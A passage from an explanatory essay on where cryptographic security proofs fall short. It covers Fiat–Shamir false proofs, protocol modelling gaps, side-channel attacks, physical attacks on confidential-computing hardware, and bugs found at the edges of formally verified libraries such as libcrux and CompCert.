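Goldreich, who would later defend security proofs against Koblitz and Menezes, accepted the model as a sanity check that can rule out some bad designs. But he advised against publishing proofs in it for the time being, because readers misunderstood them. Halevi considered the model a useful engineering tool and preferred standards with such proofs to standards without any. He wrote that attacks on real schemes might exist and just be harder to find, but that this became less likely the longer nobody published one.

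### False statements with valid proofs

In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov published *How to Prove False Statements*, which describes an attack on a verifiable computation protocol that nobody had designed to fail. In verifiable computation, one computer runs a program and produces a short proof that the output is correct, so that others can check the result without running the program themselves. Blockchain projects use it to avoid repeating the same work on many machines.

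In the interactive version of such a system, the verifier sends random challenges. A dishonest prover gets caught because it has to commit to its answers before it knows the next challenge. The Fiat–Shamir transformation removes the interaction by having the prover compute each challenge itself, as a hash of everything it has committed to so far. If the hash function were a random oracle, the prover still could not predict the challenges, and the method would be secure.

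Khovratovich and colleagues studied a well-known protocol based on GKR, a proof system named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. For any hash function, they could construct a program and a convincing proof that the program produces an output it does not. Roughly, this works because the program can compute the hash function itself, so its internal values can depend on a challenge that should have been unpredictable. The self-reference resembles the 1998 construction, but here the protocol is ordinary and only the program is contrived.

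They also showed that any program has a counterpart that computes the same results, but for which a prover can "prove" any output. A guarantee for this protocol must therefore take account of how a program is written, not only what it computes.

The attack matters most for GKR-based systems that accept programs from untrusted sources. It does not show that a prover can cheat on a program that an honest developer wrote and fixed in advance. Still, programs that compute the hash function are not unusual, because some systems prove that earlier proofs were checked correctly, and that checking involves hashing.

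Cryptographers disagreed about how worrying the result is. Matthew Green's *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) presents it as an example of how idealised models can create confidence in schemes that are "totally insecure in the real world". In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Bruce Schneier calls the paper exciting as theory but expects no practical attacks, because it extends a known problem only to "slightly less weird (but still highly contrived) situations".

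Schneier is probably right about honestly written programs. But the fact that only contrived examples fail is less reassuring than it used to be, because the contrived part in 1998 was the scheme, which its designers control, while in 2025 it was the program, which a stranger may supply on an open platform.

### Who should have checked

TLS 1.3, which protects websites, received far more formal analysis than WPA2, but its proofs assumed that each holder of a shared key always plays the same role, client or server, which is not always true in practice. Two parties that already share a key can use it to authenticate each other without certificates. In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described the "Selfie" attack, in which an attacker sends a party's own messages back to it. If that party uses the same key both as a client and as a server, it completes the handshake with itself and believes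 it has reached the other party. For example, a server that asks its partner to confirm a backup might receive the confirmation from itself.

A common reply is that in such cases the proofs did what they were meant to do. Galois, a formal verification company, made this argument in *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, a few days after KRACK was announced. It wrote that the proofs did not cover the behaviour that KRACK exploits, and that "This is not an oversight, it is intentional." On this view, the WPA2 proofs should have helped people decide where to look for problems, by showing which ones were already ruled out.

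The reply is convincing for CCM, because its condition was explicit, well known and short enough that anyone using the mode could ask whether the packet number could ever return to an earlier value. It is also convincing for the random oracle model, because Bellare and Rogaway had given a clear warning.

The argument is much less convincing for the handshake. Leaving something out of a model is different from stating it as an assumption, and readers can easily miss an omission. Galois also maintained that the models in the WPA2 proofs matched the specification as far as anyone knew, but the comparison by Cremers and colleagues shows that the handshake model left out steps in the standard. The role assumption in TLS 1.3 and the assumption about starting counters in the SSH proofs were similarly easy to overlook.

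Imprecise wording made this worse. Galois warns that researchers are tempted to write "we have proved this protocol secure" when their theorem covers less, and that the gap can contain vulnerabilities. The abstract by He and colleagues describes a proof of correctness for 802.11i, the part of the standard behind WPA2, that holds for "a variety of failure recovery strategies". A reader could understandably but wrongly conclude that these included resending a lost message.

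Jonsson was analysing an encryption mode and had no reason to study how Wi-Fi devices install keys. The work by He and colleagues came closer to finding the problem, but the text they analysed gave only pseudocode that explained how to process the handshake messages, and not when. A later amendment included a detailed diagram of the client's behaviour, which shows the client returning to an earlier state when message 3 arrives again. From then on, anyone who compared the diagram with the rule for packet numbers could have noticed the conflict.

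Few people outside the IEEE were in a good position to examine the two parts together. Green's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) blames the IEEE for writing its standards in private meetings and making them hard to obtain. A programme for researchers offered free access only six months after publication, and by then manufacturers had often built the standard into their products. Green adds that nobody seems to have done the combined analysis because protocols of this size are close to the limit of what people can reason about, and that the work needs machines. A reader replied that the proofs would not have been hard to combine, and that the standards committee would have found the bug if it had required a proof before approving the protocol.

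The reader's point about the committee seems right, even if a full proof would have been harder than the comment suggests. The IEEE could see both halves of the protocol, since the same amendment required access points to repeat message 3 and devices to reset the packet number when they installed the key. Tamarin did not exist when the IEEE approved the amendment, but someone assigned to check each condition in the CCM theorem against the rest of the standard could have found this conflict without a 70-lemma proof.

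The same procedure would not work for the random oracle model. A committee can check that a packet number never repeats, but no hash function is a random oracle, so the committee can only judge whether the difference matters for a given protocol. The 2025 result shows that this judgement can be wrong even for a protocol that experts had studied for years.

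## Attackers who watch or touch the machine

In the security games described so far, decryption is a mathematical function that takes the attacker's ciphertext and returns a message or an error. On a real machine, decryption also takes a certain time, draws a certain amount of power and reads certain memory addresses. Each of these is a side channel if an attacker can measure it.

A proof about inputs and outputs does not account for such measurements. In the proof, two programs count as the same if they always give the same answers, even if one runs longer for some keys than for others. Including running times in the proof is also difficult. When a proof turns an attacker into a method for solving a hard problem, that method has to answer the attacker's requests without knowing the secret key. Cryptographers can often construct convincing answers, but not convincing running times, because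 those depend on the key.

### Running times and error messages

*A Survey of Microarchitectural Side-channel Vulnerabilities, Attacks and Defenses in Cryptography* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) dates the subject to 1996, when Paul Kocher showed that running times alone could reveal an entire secret key. RSA decryption raises a ciphertext to a secret power d. A common method goes through the bits of d one at a time, squaring a number at every bit and also multiplying if the bit is 1 (Zhang, Jiang and Zhang, 2019, *Revisiting and Evaluating Software Side-channel Vulnerabilities and Countermeasures in Cryptographic Applications*).

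Kocher's attacker knows the ciphertexts and measures how long each decryption takes in total. Suppose the attacker already knows the first k of the w bits of d. The attacker can repeat the calculation up to that point for every ciphertext and subtract the time it should have taken. The remaining times vary from one ciphertext to the next by roughly

variance = Var(measurement noise) + (w − k)·Var(one step)

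The attacker then guesses the next bit and subtracts the time for that step too. A correct guess lowers the variance by the variance of one step's time. A wrong guess raises it by about as much, because the subtracted time is unrelated to what the machine did. The attacker can therefore confirm the bits one by one, which takes about a thousand decisions for a 1,024-bit exponent.

Kocher also proposed a defence called blinding. Before decrypting c, the machine picks a random number r and multiplies c by rᵉ, where e is the public exponent. Decryption then gives cᵈ·r, and the machine divides by r. The attacker no longer knows which number the machine is working on, so the predictions fail. OpenSSL, the most widely used encryption library, turned blinding on by default only in 2003, after David Brumley and Dan Boneh had recovered a private key from a web server across a local network. By then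 Kocher and two colleagues had extracted keys from smart cards by measuring how much power the cards used.

A machine can also leak information through its error messages. TLS used to attach an integrity tag to each message, pad the result to a whole number of blocks and encrypt it in CBC mode. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that this combination of tag and encryption was secure, in a model that left out the padding. A year later Serge Vaudenay showed that an attacker could decrypt a byte by learning from error messages whether the receiver had accepted the padding. In CBC mode, flipping a bit in one ciphertext block flips the same bit in the next decrypted block. The attacker can try different values for a byte until the receiver accepts the padding and then work out the original byte, which takes 128 attempts on average.

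The attacker needs only a receiver that reacts differently to bad padding and to a bad tag, which cryptographers call a padding oracle. Bleichenbacher's attack on PKCS#1, which Damgård used to argue for proofs, exploited the same kind of leak in RSA encryption.

TLS already encrypted its error messages, so an eavesdropper could not read them. In 2003 Vaudenay and three colleagues instead measured how long the server took to reply. A server that found bad padding skipped the tag check and replied sooner. They used this difference to recover an email password that the victim's software sent in many separate connections. Developers responded by making servers compute a tag whether or not the padding was valid.

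The server still had to decide how much data to compute the tag over, and computing it over more data took slightly longer. The 2008 standard for TLS 1.2 described this remaining timing channel as "not believed to be large enough to be exploitable". In 2013 Nadhem AlFardan and Kenneth Paterson exploited it with an attack called Lucky Thirteen, which relied on timing differences on the order of a microsecond. The basic version needed about 2²³ connections, or 8 million, to recover one block of a message.

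OpenSSL then rewrote the check to take the same time in every case. The new code omitted a length check, and in 2016 Juraj Somorovsky found that this had created another padding oracle. It was easier to use than Lucky Thirteen because the server sent a different error message. TLS 1.3 removed CBC in 2018, and as with SSH, abandoning the mode worked better than patching it.

### Constant-time code

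The rewrite used a technique called constant-time programming. Despite the name, such code may vary in running time, as long as the variation does not depend on secret data. Zhang and colleagues trace software side channels to two causes. A program may run different instructions depending on a secret, or it may read a memory address that depends on one. The second leaks information because processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, so another program on the same machine can time its own memory accesses to find out which addresses the victim used.

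Constant-time code avoids both. For example, to choose between a and b according to a secret bit, an ordinary program would branch to one instruction or the other. A constant-time program first turns the bit into a mask m that consists entirely of zeros or entirely of ones, and then computes

result = (a AND NOT m) OR (b AND m)

Constant-time code performs the same operations on the same memory addresses whatever the value of a secret bit. Programmers usually also avoid instructions such as division, which take longer for some numbers on some processors.

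Researchers have turned this rule into a definition that they can prove things about. Let L(p, s) be the list of every branch a program takes and every address it uses when it runs on public input p and secret s. The program is constant-time if

L(p, s) = L(p, s′) for every p and every pair of secrets s and s′

Several cryptographic libraries have machine-checked proofs of this property. The model used in these proofs includes side channels by letting the attacker see L as well as the output. But the proofs assume that the processor reveals nothing else about the secret, and three attacks showed that it reveals more.

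Spectre, which several groups of researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploits speculative execution. When a processor reaches a branch whose outcome is not yet available, it predicts the outcome and continues. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the cache. While the processor is following a wrong prediction, even a program with a correct constant-time proof may run instructions in an order the program's logic forbids, and use a secret as a memory address.

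Hertzbleed (2022) turned a power side channel into a timing side channel. A processor under heavy load lowers its clock speed to stay within a power limit. Its power consumption depends slightly on the data it handles, so its speed can depend on the data too. The researchers used this to recover keys over a network from two implementations of SIKE, a candidate for encryption that could withstand quantum computers. The attacks took 36 and 89 hours. Mathematicians separately broke SIKE itself in the summer of 2022.

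GoFetch (2024) exploits a feature of Apple's processors that tries to load data before a program needs it. The feature examines values in memory and, if one looks like an address, fetches the data stored there. A secret value can therefore affect the cache even though the program never uses it as an address. The researchers extracted keys from four cryptographic programs, including OpenSSL's Diffie–Hellman key exchange, but they needed to run their own program on the same machine.

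| Attack | Assumption that failed | Processors affected | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre | The processor runs only instructions that the program's logic reaches | Most modern processors, including those from Intel and AMD and many Arm designs | Updates to processors and operating systems, but one variant left largely to software developers |
| Hertzbleed | The same instructions take the same time for all data | All Intel processors and many AMD ones | No processor update planned, and guidance for programmers |
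| GoFetch | The processor does not treat ordinary data as addresses | Apple M1, M2 and M3 | Instructions for a setting that turns the feature off on the M3, but not on the M1 or M2 |

Constant-time code is still worth writing because it stops attacks like Kocher's and most cache attacks. The M3 setting points to a more durable repair. Arm and Intel now document modes in which the time certain instructions take does not depend on the data, so programmers can rely on the manufacturer's written commitment instead of a guess. As with OpenSSH's response to Terrapin, the engineers changed the real system to fit the model.

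Even so, successors to Spectre have kept appearing. *SKYFALL*, an attack on AMD processors made public in 2026, exploits gaps in AMD's defences against an earlier attack from the same family. It lets the software that controls a machine read data from the protected virtual machines that customers run on it.

### Hardware that shuts out its owner

A cloud customer runs programs on somebody else's computer, and the owner can normally read everything in its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts the customer's memory and blocks even the operating system and the hypervisor (the program that manages the virtual machines) from accessing it. The main products for servers are Intel's SGX and TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Nvidia's Confidential Computing for graphics processors. Before sending any data, customers can ask for an attestation, a report that identifies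 the software running and is signed with a key held by the hardware.

These products have documented limits. Lou and colleagues noted in 2021 that the basic design "does not consider side-channel attacks". The design also makes some of these attacks easier, because a hostile operating system can interrupt the protected program at any time and take finer measurements. In April 2026 a group from San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google reported that a malicious cloud host could infer data from the memory accesses of Intel's protected machines. Intel replied in *TDXRay* (2026) that software inside the protected area can prevent this by following the company's advice on side channels. AMD, in its own *TDXRay*, called the techniques known, documented and out of scope.

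Both replies amount to asking customers to write constant-time code. That is reasonable for a cryptographic library, but few customers could rewrite a database or an operating system this way, and they bought the product partly to move existing programs to the cloud unchanged.

AMD did accept *SKYFALL* as a vulnerability and assigned it an official identifier, a CVE. A second attack from the same month, Mior, also lets a rogue host change protected memory and forge attestation reports, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). Both attacks require only control of the machine's software, and these products are supposed to stop attackers who have that control.

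### Physical access for under $1,000

Memory encryption protects against an attacker who opens the server, removes a memory module and reads it elsewhere. It is weaker against one who opens the server and watches or alters the traffic between the processor and the memory while the machine is running.

One reason is that the encryption is deterministic. The same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext, so an observer can tell when a value repeats, and the encryption fails the IND-CPA definition. Another is that the products don't check freshness, so the processor can't detect whether the data it reads from memory are current or an old copy. Intel's first version of SGX did check freshness, but only for a small region of memory. The makers dropped the check in server products so that they could protect much more memory.

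Researchers had estimated that the equipment for such attacks cost around $170,000. Four projects in 2025 and 2026 reduced the cost to $1,000 or less.

| Attack | Published cost | What the attacker does | Products affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | About $50 | Alters or replays memory | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Up to $1,000 | Reads encrypted traffic | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory |
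| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Reads encrypted traffic | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with the newer DDR5 memory, and Nvidia's product indirectly |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 in parts | Makes the processor read old data | Intel TDX, the server version of SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory |

TEE.fail also shows that constant-time code helps little here. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack extracted signing keys from OpenSSL even though its code was constant-time. Such code uses the same addresses and instructions whatever the secret is, but the values it writes to memory still depend on the secret, and deterministic encryption lets an observer see when those values repeat.

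The worst consequence is the theft of attestation keys. TEE.fail recovered some from fully updated machines that Intel's systems still listed as trustworthy. Anyone with such a key can sign an attestation report for an unprotected computer. TEE.fail used this to run AI workloads without Nvidia's protection while making them appear protected.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result without stealing a key. On Intel TDX, the attack gave the attackers' own virtual machine the attestation of a legitimate one. It also let them read the memory of other customers' machines under TDX's default settings. An optional mode with stronger integrity checks prevented the memory reads but not the forged attestation.

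### How the makers replied

Intel (2025) called WireTap and Battering RAM "outside the scope of the boundary of protection" and did not plan to issue a CVE. It cited a 2021 technical paper that had already stated this limit, and suggested the stronger integrity mode on newer processors as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. After the TEE.fail attack followed in October, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept the same position.

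AMD also declined to act. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), published at the end of September, and its response to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), both refer readers to a table in the product's technical paper that lists the threats the product covers.

AMD has sometimes responded to physical attacks even though its threat model excludes them. In December 2024 it assigned a CVE to BadRAM, an earlier attack on memory modules for which physical access was one of several routes. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes another physical attack and states that it "falls outside the SEV-SNP threat model", but AMD still supplied updates as an extra layer of defence. AMD seems to respond when an update can solve the problem. It has relied on the exclusion when the memory hardware was built without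 freshness, which no update can add.

### When an exclusion is fair

The makers have a good case for the exclusion. They published the limits before any of the four attacks, and every security claim has limits. Checking the freshness of a server's entire memory would slow it down. Even without that check, the hardware makes spying considerably harder, because an intruder who has taken over the provider's software from another country still cannot physically reach the machine. Large cloud companies guard their data centres, and a customer who trusts that protection loses little from the exclusion.

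The advertising, however, could easily give buyers a different impression. In *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, an article on Intel's website, Valamehr (2026) writes that TDX aims to protect sensitive workloads "even against compromised hypervisors or malicious insiders". An insider at a cloud company may well have a key to the server room. Intel (2026) also promises "end-to-end protection" for sensitive AI workloads in its annual security report.

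Some of the companies that build on the hardware have gone further. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a news article about TEE.fail, criticizes "exaggerated promises and misconceptions coming from the big and small players". Specialists have used loose wording too. Wilke (2025), a dissertation on attacks against these products, introduces them by stating that "physical attacks are prevented by memory encryption". Three months after the dissertation, AMD thanked Luca Wilke for helping to report a physical attack.

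De Meulemeester and colleagues argue that physical access is a realistic threat in the cloud. Installing their device takes one short visit, and the attacker can then do everything else through software. A technician or contractor could make that visit, someone could tamper with the machine during delivery, or a government could compel the provider to allow access.

Customers therefore need a way to check that their machine is physically secure. Intel tells them to "understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting", and adds that a provider can use its machines' certificates to show which ones it controls. This could work, but only if the customer's software checks that information and the connection ends at the machine in the report.

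Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden casts doubt on the second condition. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), attestation in a widely used protocol establishes which software is running but not where the server is. An attacker who has compromised one machine can redirect a customer's connection to that machine while the customer checks a legitimate machine's attestation report. The group tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected systems included the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

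Together with stolen attestation keys, this weakens the argument about guarded data centres. An attacker can buy a server of the same type, extract its key at home and pose as a trustworthy machine without entering the customer's data centre. One badly guarded server anywhere may be enough for this attack, unless the customer accepts only machines on a list from the provider.

Whether the exclusion is fair therefore depends on why the customer bought the product. It is fair to a company that trusts its cloud provider and wants protection from outside hackers and other tenants, provided its software also checks whose machine it has reached. It is much less fair to a customer who wants to avoid trusting the provider, because the provider always has physical access. It is least fair on blockchain networks that let strangers contribute their own servers, where the machine's owner is the main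 adversary and can take as long as necessary to attach a device to it.

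## Verified software and the edge of its proof

A correct proof about a protocol doesn't show that the software follows it. In formal verification, developers prove things about the program itself, and a second program, called a proof assistant, checks every step of the argument. This rules out slips like the one that went unnoticed for seven years in the proof for OAEP. But every verified program depends on code and statements that nobody has proved. The verification boundary is the line between code with a machine-checked proof and code that people trust without one.

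### From the standard to the running program

A verified cryptographic library typically comes about in five steps.

1. Developers translate the official standard by hand into a formal specification.
2. They write the program in an ordinary language such as C or Rust, and a tool translates it into the language of the proof assistant.
3. They write a proof that the translated program matches the specification for every allowed input. The proof assistant checks it, often with the help of an automatic solver.
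4. A compiler turns the original program into machine code.
5. Programmers connect the result to an application with wrappers, which convert data, handle errors and choose the fastest version for each processor.

The proof assistant checks only the third step. If the specification misstates the standard, a valid proof shows only that the program matches the incorrect specification. A wrapper can pass the wrong data to a verified function or ignore an error the function returns. The translated model can also differ from the program that runs, and Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* describes cases of this.

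The third step has weak points too. Proofs often use axioms, statements the solver accepts without proof, such as a description of what a processor instruction does. Developers can also tell the proof assistant to "admit" part of the code, or accept the claims about it unchecked. This saves time while a proof is slow or unfinished, but the proof never runs if nobody changes the setting.

### Thirteen bugs in two libraries

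All these kinds of error except translation faults occurred in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from Cryspen (called CE Labs in some versions of the paper and related posts). *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen bugs in them, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs.

Kobeissi runs Symbolic Software, a consultancy in the same field that sells cryptographic audits and formal verification. In May 2026 it released *hpke-ng*, a competitor to hpke-rs. Its bug reports give file names and line numbers, so others can check them, but its judgements about Cryspen call for more caution.

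Two of the algorithms in libcrux, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are designed to withstand quantum computers. Devices use ML-KEM to agree on a secret key and ML-DSA to sign data. The messaging app Signal uses libcrux's ML-KEM in its ratchet, the mechanism that keeps replacing the encryption keys during a conversation. *The ML-KEM Braid Protocol* (Schmidt, 2025) specifies how two phones use ML-KEM to produce a sequence of shared secrets.

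Normally, one phone takes the other's public key and makes a shared secret and a ciphertext in a single call. Signal wanted to start before the whole key had arrived, so Cryspen added an interface with two calls. In the copy of Signal's code in Docs.rs' *spqr-syft 0.85.3-beta.5*, the first call needs only a 64-byte header and produces the secret and 960 bytes of ciphertext. The second produces the other 128 bytes once the remaining 1,152 bytes of the key are available. Between the calls, the phone keeps 2,080 bytes of intermediate data.

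Computers differ in the order in which they store the bytes of a number. The number 258, for example, consists of the bytes 1 and 2, and a program that reads them in the opposite order gets 513. Libcrux has several versions of its code for different processors, and they handled byte order inconsistently. According to Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, a summary of Kobeissi's paper, the inconsistency affected the new interface, and users on several operating systems could not decrypt some messages until a fix arrived.

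Signal's code around these calls has machine-checked conditions too, but they check only the lengths of the byte strings, so a string of the right length passes even if its bytes are in the wrong order. The code also makes the verification tool assume that the first call into libcrux succeeds.

### A specification with the wrong constant

In the Signal case the running program was wrong. In the case of ML-KEM decompression, the program was right and the specification was wrong.

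ML-KEM shortens its ciphertexts by rounding numbers between 0 and 3,328 to d bits. Decompression reverses this approximately by multiplying a d-bit number x by 3,329, dividing by 2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest integer. To round a division by N this way, a program adds N/2 and then rounds down, so the correct formula is

⌊(3329·x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

Cryspen's specification instead contained

⌊(3329·x + 1664) / 2ᵈ⌋

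The constant 1,664 belongs to compression, which divides by 3,329. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* gives examples of the effect:

| d | x | Specification | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 832 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2,496 | 1,665 |
| 4 | 1 | 312 | 208 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The specification is wrong, though the post overstates the error when it says that the two formulas disagree on every input for all five values of d that ML-KEM uses. They do for d = 1, 4, 5 and 10, but for d = 11 they differ on only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs.

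The error had been there since the first version of the file in August 2024. The program and this specification compute different functions, so an attempt to prove that they matched would have failed and exposed the mistake. But the build accepted the module that should have contained the proof without checking it, while Cryspen's status page listed the module as fully verified.

The other three errors in this group also look like small oversights. The specification of ML-KEM encryption left out a mathematical transformation that the program performs. A statement in another proof limited 12-bit numbers, which go up to 4,095, to a single bit. The build classed the module containing that statement as slow and by default accepted it without checking its proofs, and Symbolic Software found no script that turned the full check on.

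The last error involved axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. Part of the ML-DSA specification defined a multiplication of x and y as x·x, but the axioms described ordinary multiplication, which is what the processor does. Nobody had shown that the axioms agreed with the definition. The definition was hidden from the solver, and as long as it stayed hidden, the solver's conclusions could still be true of the real instruction. Kobeissi's conclusion in Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) that when axioms are false, "'verified' is an empty word" therefore seems too strong here.

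### Five types of failure

Kobeissi sorts the bugs into five types, which Red Sky Alliance summarizes:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Platform-specific code behaves differently from the model | A substitute for a missing ARM instruction corrupted hash values |
| Code that calls verified functions omits a check or mishandles an error | hpke-rs did not reject an all-zero shared secret, as its standard requires |
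| The specification lacks a rule that some users need | libcrux accepted two forms of the same ECDSA signature, while Bitcoin's rules allow one |
| Code that joins verified parts contains a mistake | An ML-DSA check tested the previous count instead of the current one |
| The specification or proof is wrong | The decompression constant |

The ARM error became known earlier, in November 2025, when Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux generated different keys from the same seed on two ARM machines. GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025) states that the fault was in an unverified fallback and led to incorrect shared secrets and invalid signatures.

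The bugs vary in seriousness. In hpke-rs, a message counter returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, which made the library reuse nonces. The KRACK attack caused the same problem in Wi-Fi. Nonce reuse is dangerous, but few applications send that many messages in one session. Another bug reduced the randomness of some signing keys from 256 to 251 bits. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) accepts that this is still enough to prevent guessing.

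The ML-DSA standard requires the verifier to reject a signature if any number in one part of it is too large. For one set of parameters, the code set the limit at 1,048,380 instead of 524,092. The signature format cannot represent numbers above 524,288, so this security check could never reject anything. Cryspen fixed this bug and the faulty count in March 2026.

Kobeissi also examined Amazon's verified cryptographic code and found the same types of failure, but the two organisations handled them differently. Amazon states that it has verified only parts of its libraries, runs the proofs automatically after every code change, and keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified on which platform.

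For example, mlkem-native, the ML-KEM code in Amazon's library, comes with a long document that describes the scope, assumptions and risks of its proofs and invites readers to report any risks it leaves out. However, ICMC's *Understanding Formal Verification* (2026), a conference announcement, presents mlkem-native as a case in which the chosen verification approach missed something.

### Cryspen's reply

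Cryspen answered a week after the first bug reports. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) agrees that verified software can have bugs and lists what its users must still trust, including the proof assistant, translation tools, compiler and all unverified modules. Karthikeyan Bhargavan is Cryspen's chief research scientist and wrote the ML-KEM specification that contained the wrong constant.

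The reply relies mainly on the record of HACL*, an older verified library that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers wrote 245,000 lines of verified code, from which a tool generates 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Another 1,800 lines of C are unverified stubs, or connecting code. In nine years HACL* has had "several bugs". Two were in specifications, but users more often found bugs in the stubs, for example in code that handles byte order. Bhargavan doesn't give the total number of bugs, but the stubs are little more than 1% as long as the generated code, so bugs seem to have been heavily concentrated in them.

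Bhargavan wrote of libcrux that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software then published its findings about the specifications and proofs. Whether they refute the claim depends on what "verified code" means. None of the four errors makes a program compute a wrong result, so the claim may still be true of the code that runs. But Cryspen had told users that some of libcrux's modules were verified when the build had not checked them. *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024), Rust Digger's copy of the library's description, lists serialization and the generic high-level algorithms as verified code.

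The two sides also contradict each other about the build. Bhargavan writes that Cryspen accepts a change only after all the code passes verification, but Symbolic Software reports that the default settings skip entire modules. The statements cannot both be true of those modules, and Symbolic Software's is more convincing because it includes the settings.

Cryspen's earlier wording left it open to the criticism. In *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (2025), Bhargavan described the ML-KEM implementation as verified for correctness and "secret independence", essentially the constant-time property. The more careful 2026 reply explains that a compiler can undo this protection and that Cryspen proves nothing about side channels in the compiled program. Bhargavan also announced clearer documentation.

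They still disagree about how the bugs were disclosed. Symbolic Software accuses Cryspen of blocking its account, closing its proposed fixes and later adopting them. In its reply, Cryspen asks reviewers to work with it constructively and patiently. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides with Kobeissi, Bhargavan later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories."

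The running code may be more reliable than this argument suggests. In cross-tests by bshastry, libcrux's ML-KEM encryption step produced output identical to that of two independent implementations. That fits the account of the decompression error, in which only the specification was wrong.

### Older studies of verified software

Two older studies, by people who had not built the software they tested, found a similar pattern. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data consistent across several servers. Through code review and testing, they found 16 bugs:

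- Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Nine of these made servers crash or hang.
- Two were in specifications.
- Three were in the verification tools, and two of those could lead the tools to accept incorrect programs.

One bug in Verdi resembles the gap in the first SSH proof. The server handled each request as if it had arrived in one piece, and could crash when only part had arrived. Another part of Verdi crashed in code that a tool had generated from verified source. The logic was correct, but the program ran out of memory for nested function calls, which the proof did not cover.

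IronFleet's specification did not require servers to carry out each request exactly once. To show this, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines so that the server no longer filtered out duplicates, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and that their definition of correctness did not include exactly-once execution, and they added a comment to the code to clarify this.

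Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for errors in the distributed protocols, which are notoriously hard to implement. They found none, although even mature unverified systems have many such errors. The code at the boundary was only a few hundred lines long, so they built a testing tool that focuses on it and detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

In the other study, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr tested compilers with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. They compiled each random program with several compilers and compared the results, because a disagreement means that at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs.

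One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. Csmith found six bugs that made CompCert produce wrong code, all in the front end, which had no proof at the time. Two more bugs came from an incomplete model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert could generate an instruction containing a number too large for its field, though the assembler rejected it. Csmith also caused a handful of crashes.

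CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. Csmith later ran for about six years of processor time without finding another case of wrong code in CompCert, the only compiler in the study with this result. But Jeehoon Kang and colleagues later found two bugs in the verified part of CompCert that an incomplete specification and an invalid axiom had hidden.

| Software | Bugs in unverified code | Bugs in specifications, models or proofs | Bugs in verification tools |
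|---|---|---|---|
| libcrux and hpke-rs | 9 | 4 | None reported |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| CompCert, 2011 tests | 6, not counting crashes | 2 | None reported |
| HACL* | Most, without a count | 2 | None reported |

The results from Csmith and from Fonseca and colleagues are good evidence that proofs removed most of the bugs from the verified parts. The researchers used different methods, and people who expect errors at the boundary will search there first. But Csmith generated its tests without information about which parts of CompCert had proofs, and Fonseca and colleagues deliberately searched the verified protocols.

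### Bugs that tests had missed

*A blueprint for formal verification of Apple corecrypto* (2026) describes a more ambitious project. Apple verified the implementations of ML-KEM and ML-DSA in corecrypto, a library that runs on more than 2.5 billion devices. Engineers translated the C code by hand into Cryptol, a language for describing cryptographic algorithms, and used a tool called SAW to check that the two agree. Another tool translated the Cryptol into the language of the proof assistant Isabelle, where the engineers proved that it matches the official standards. They also proved that the faster assembly versions of some routines are equivalent to the C routines they replace. The work took more than 50,000 proof steps.

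The proofs exposed a missing step in an early version of Apple's ML-DSA code. In rare cases, a number could fall outside the range required by the next routine, making the output wrong. Apple's existing tests had missed the error, and the engineers corrected it before it reached any product. They also found a mistake in another group's proof and repaired it for the parameters that Apple uses.

This is Apple's own account, but it explains well why tests miss such errors. A routine can pass its own tests and still produce a value that the next routine does not accept, and random inputs may almost never trigger the problem. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) gives a similar example from a Rust version of a hash function. The code was correct when a program requested all the output at once, but could return wrong bytes when the program requested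 it over several calls, as ML-KEM and ML-DSA do. The verifiers found the error because they could not complete the proof for one case.

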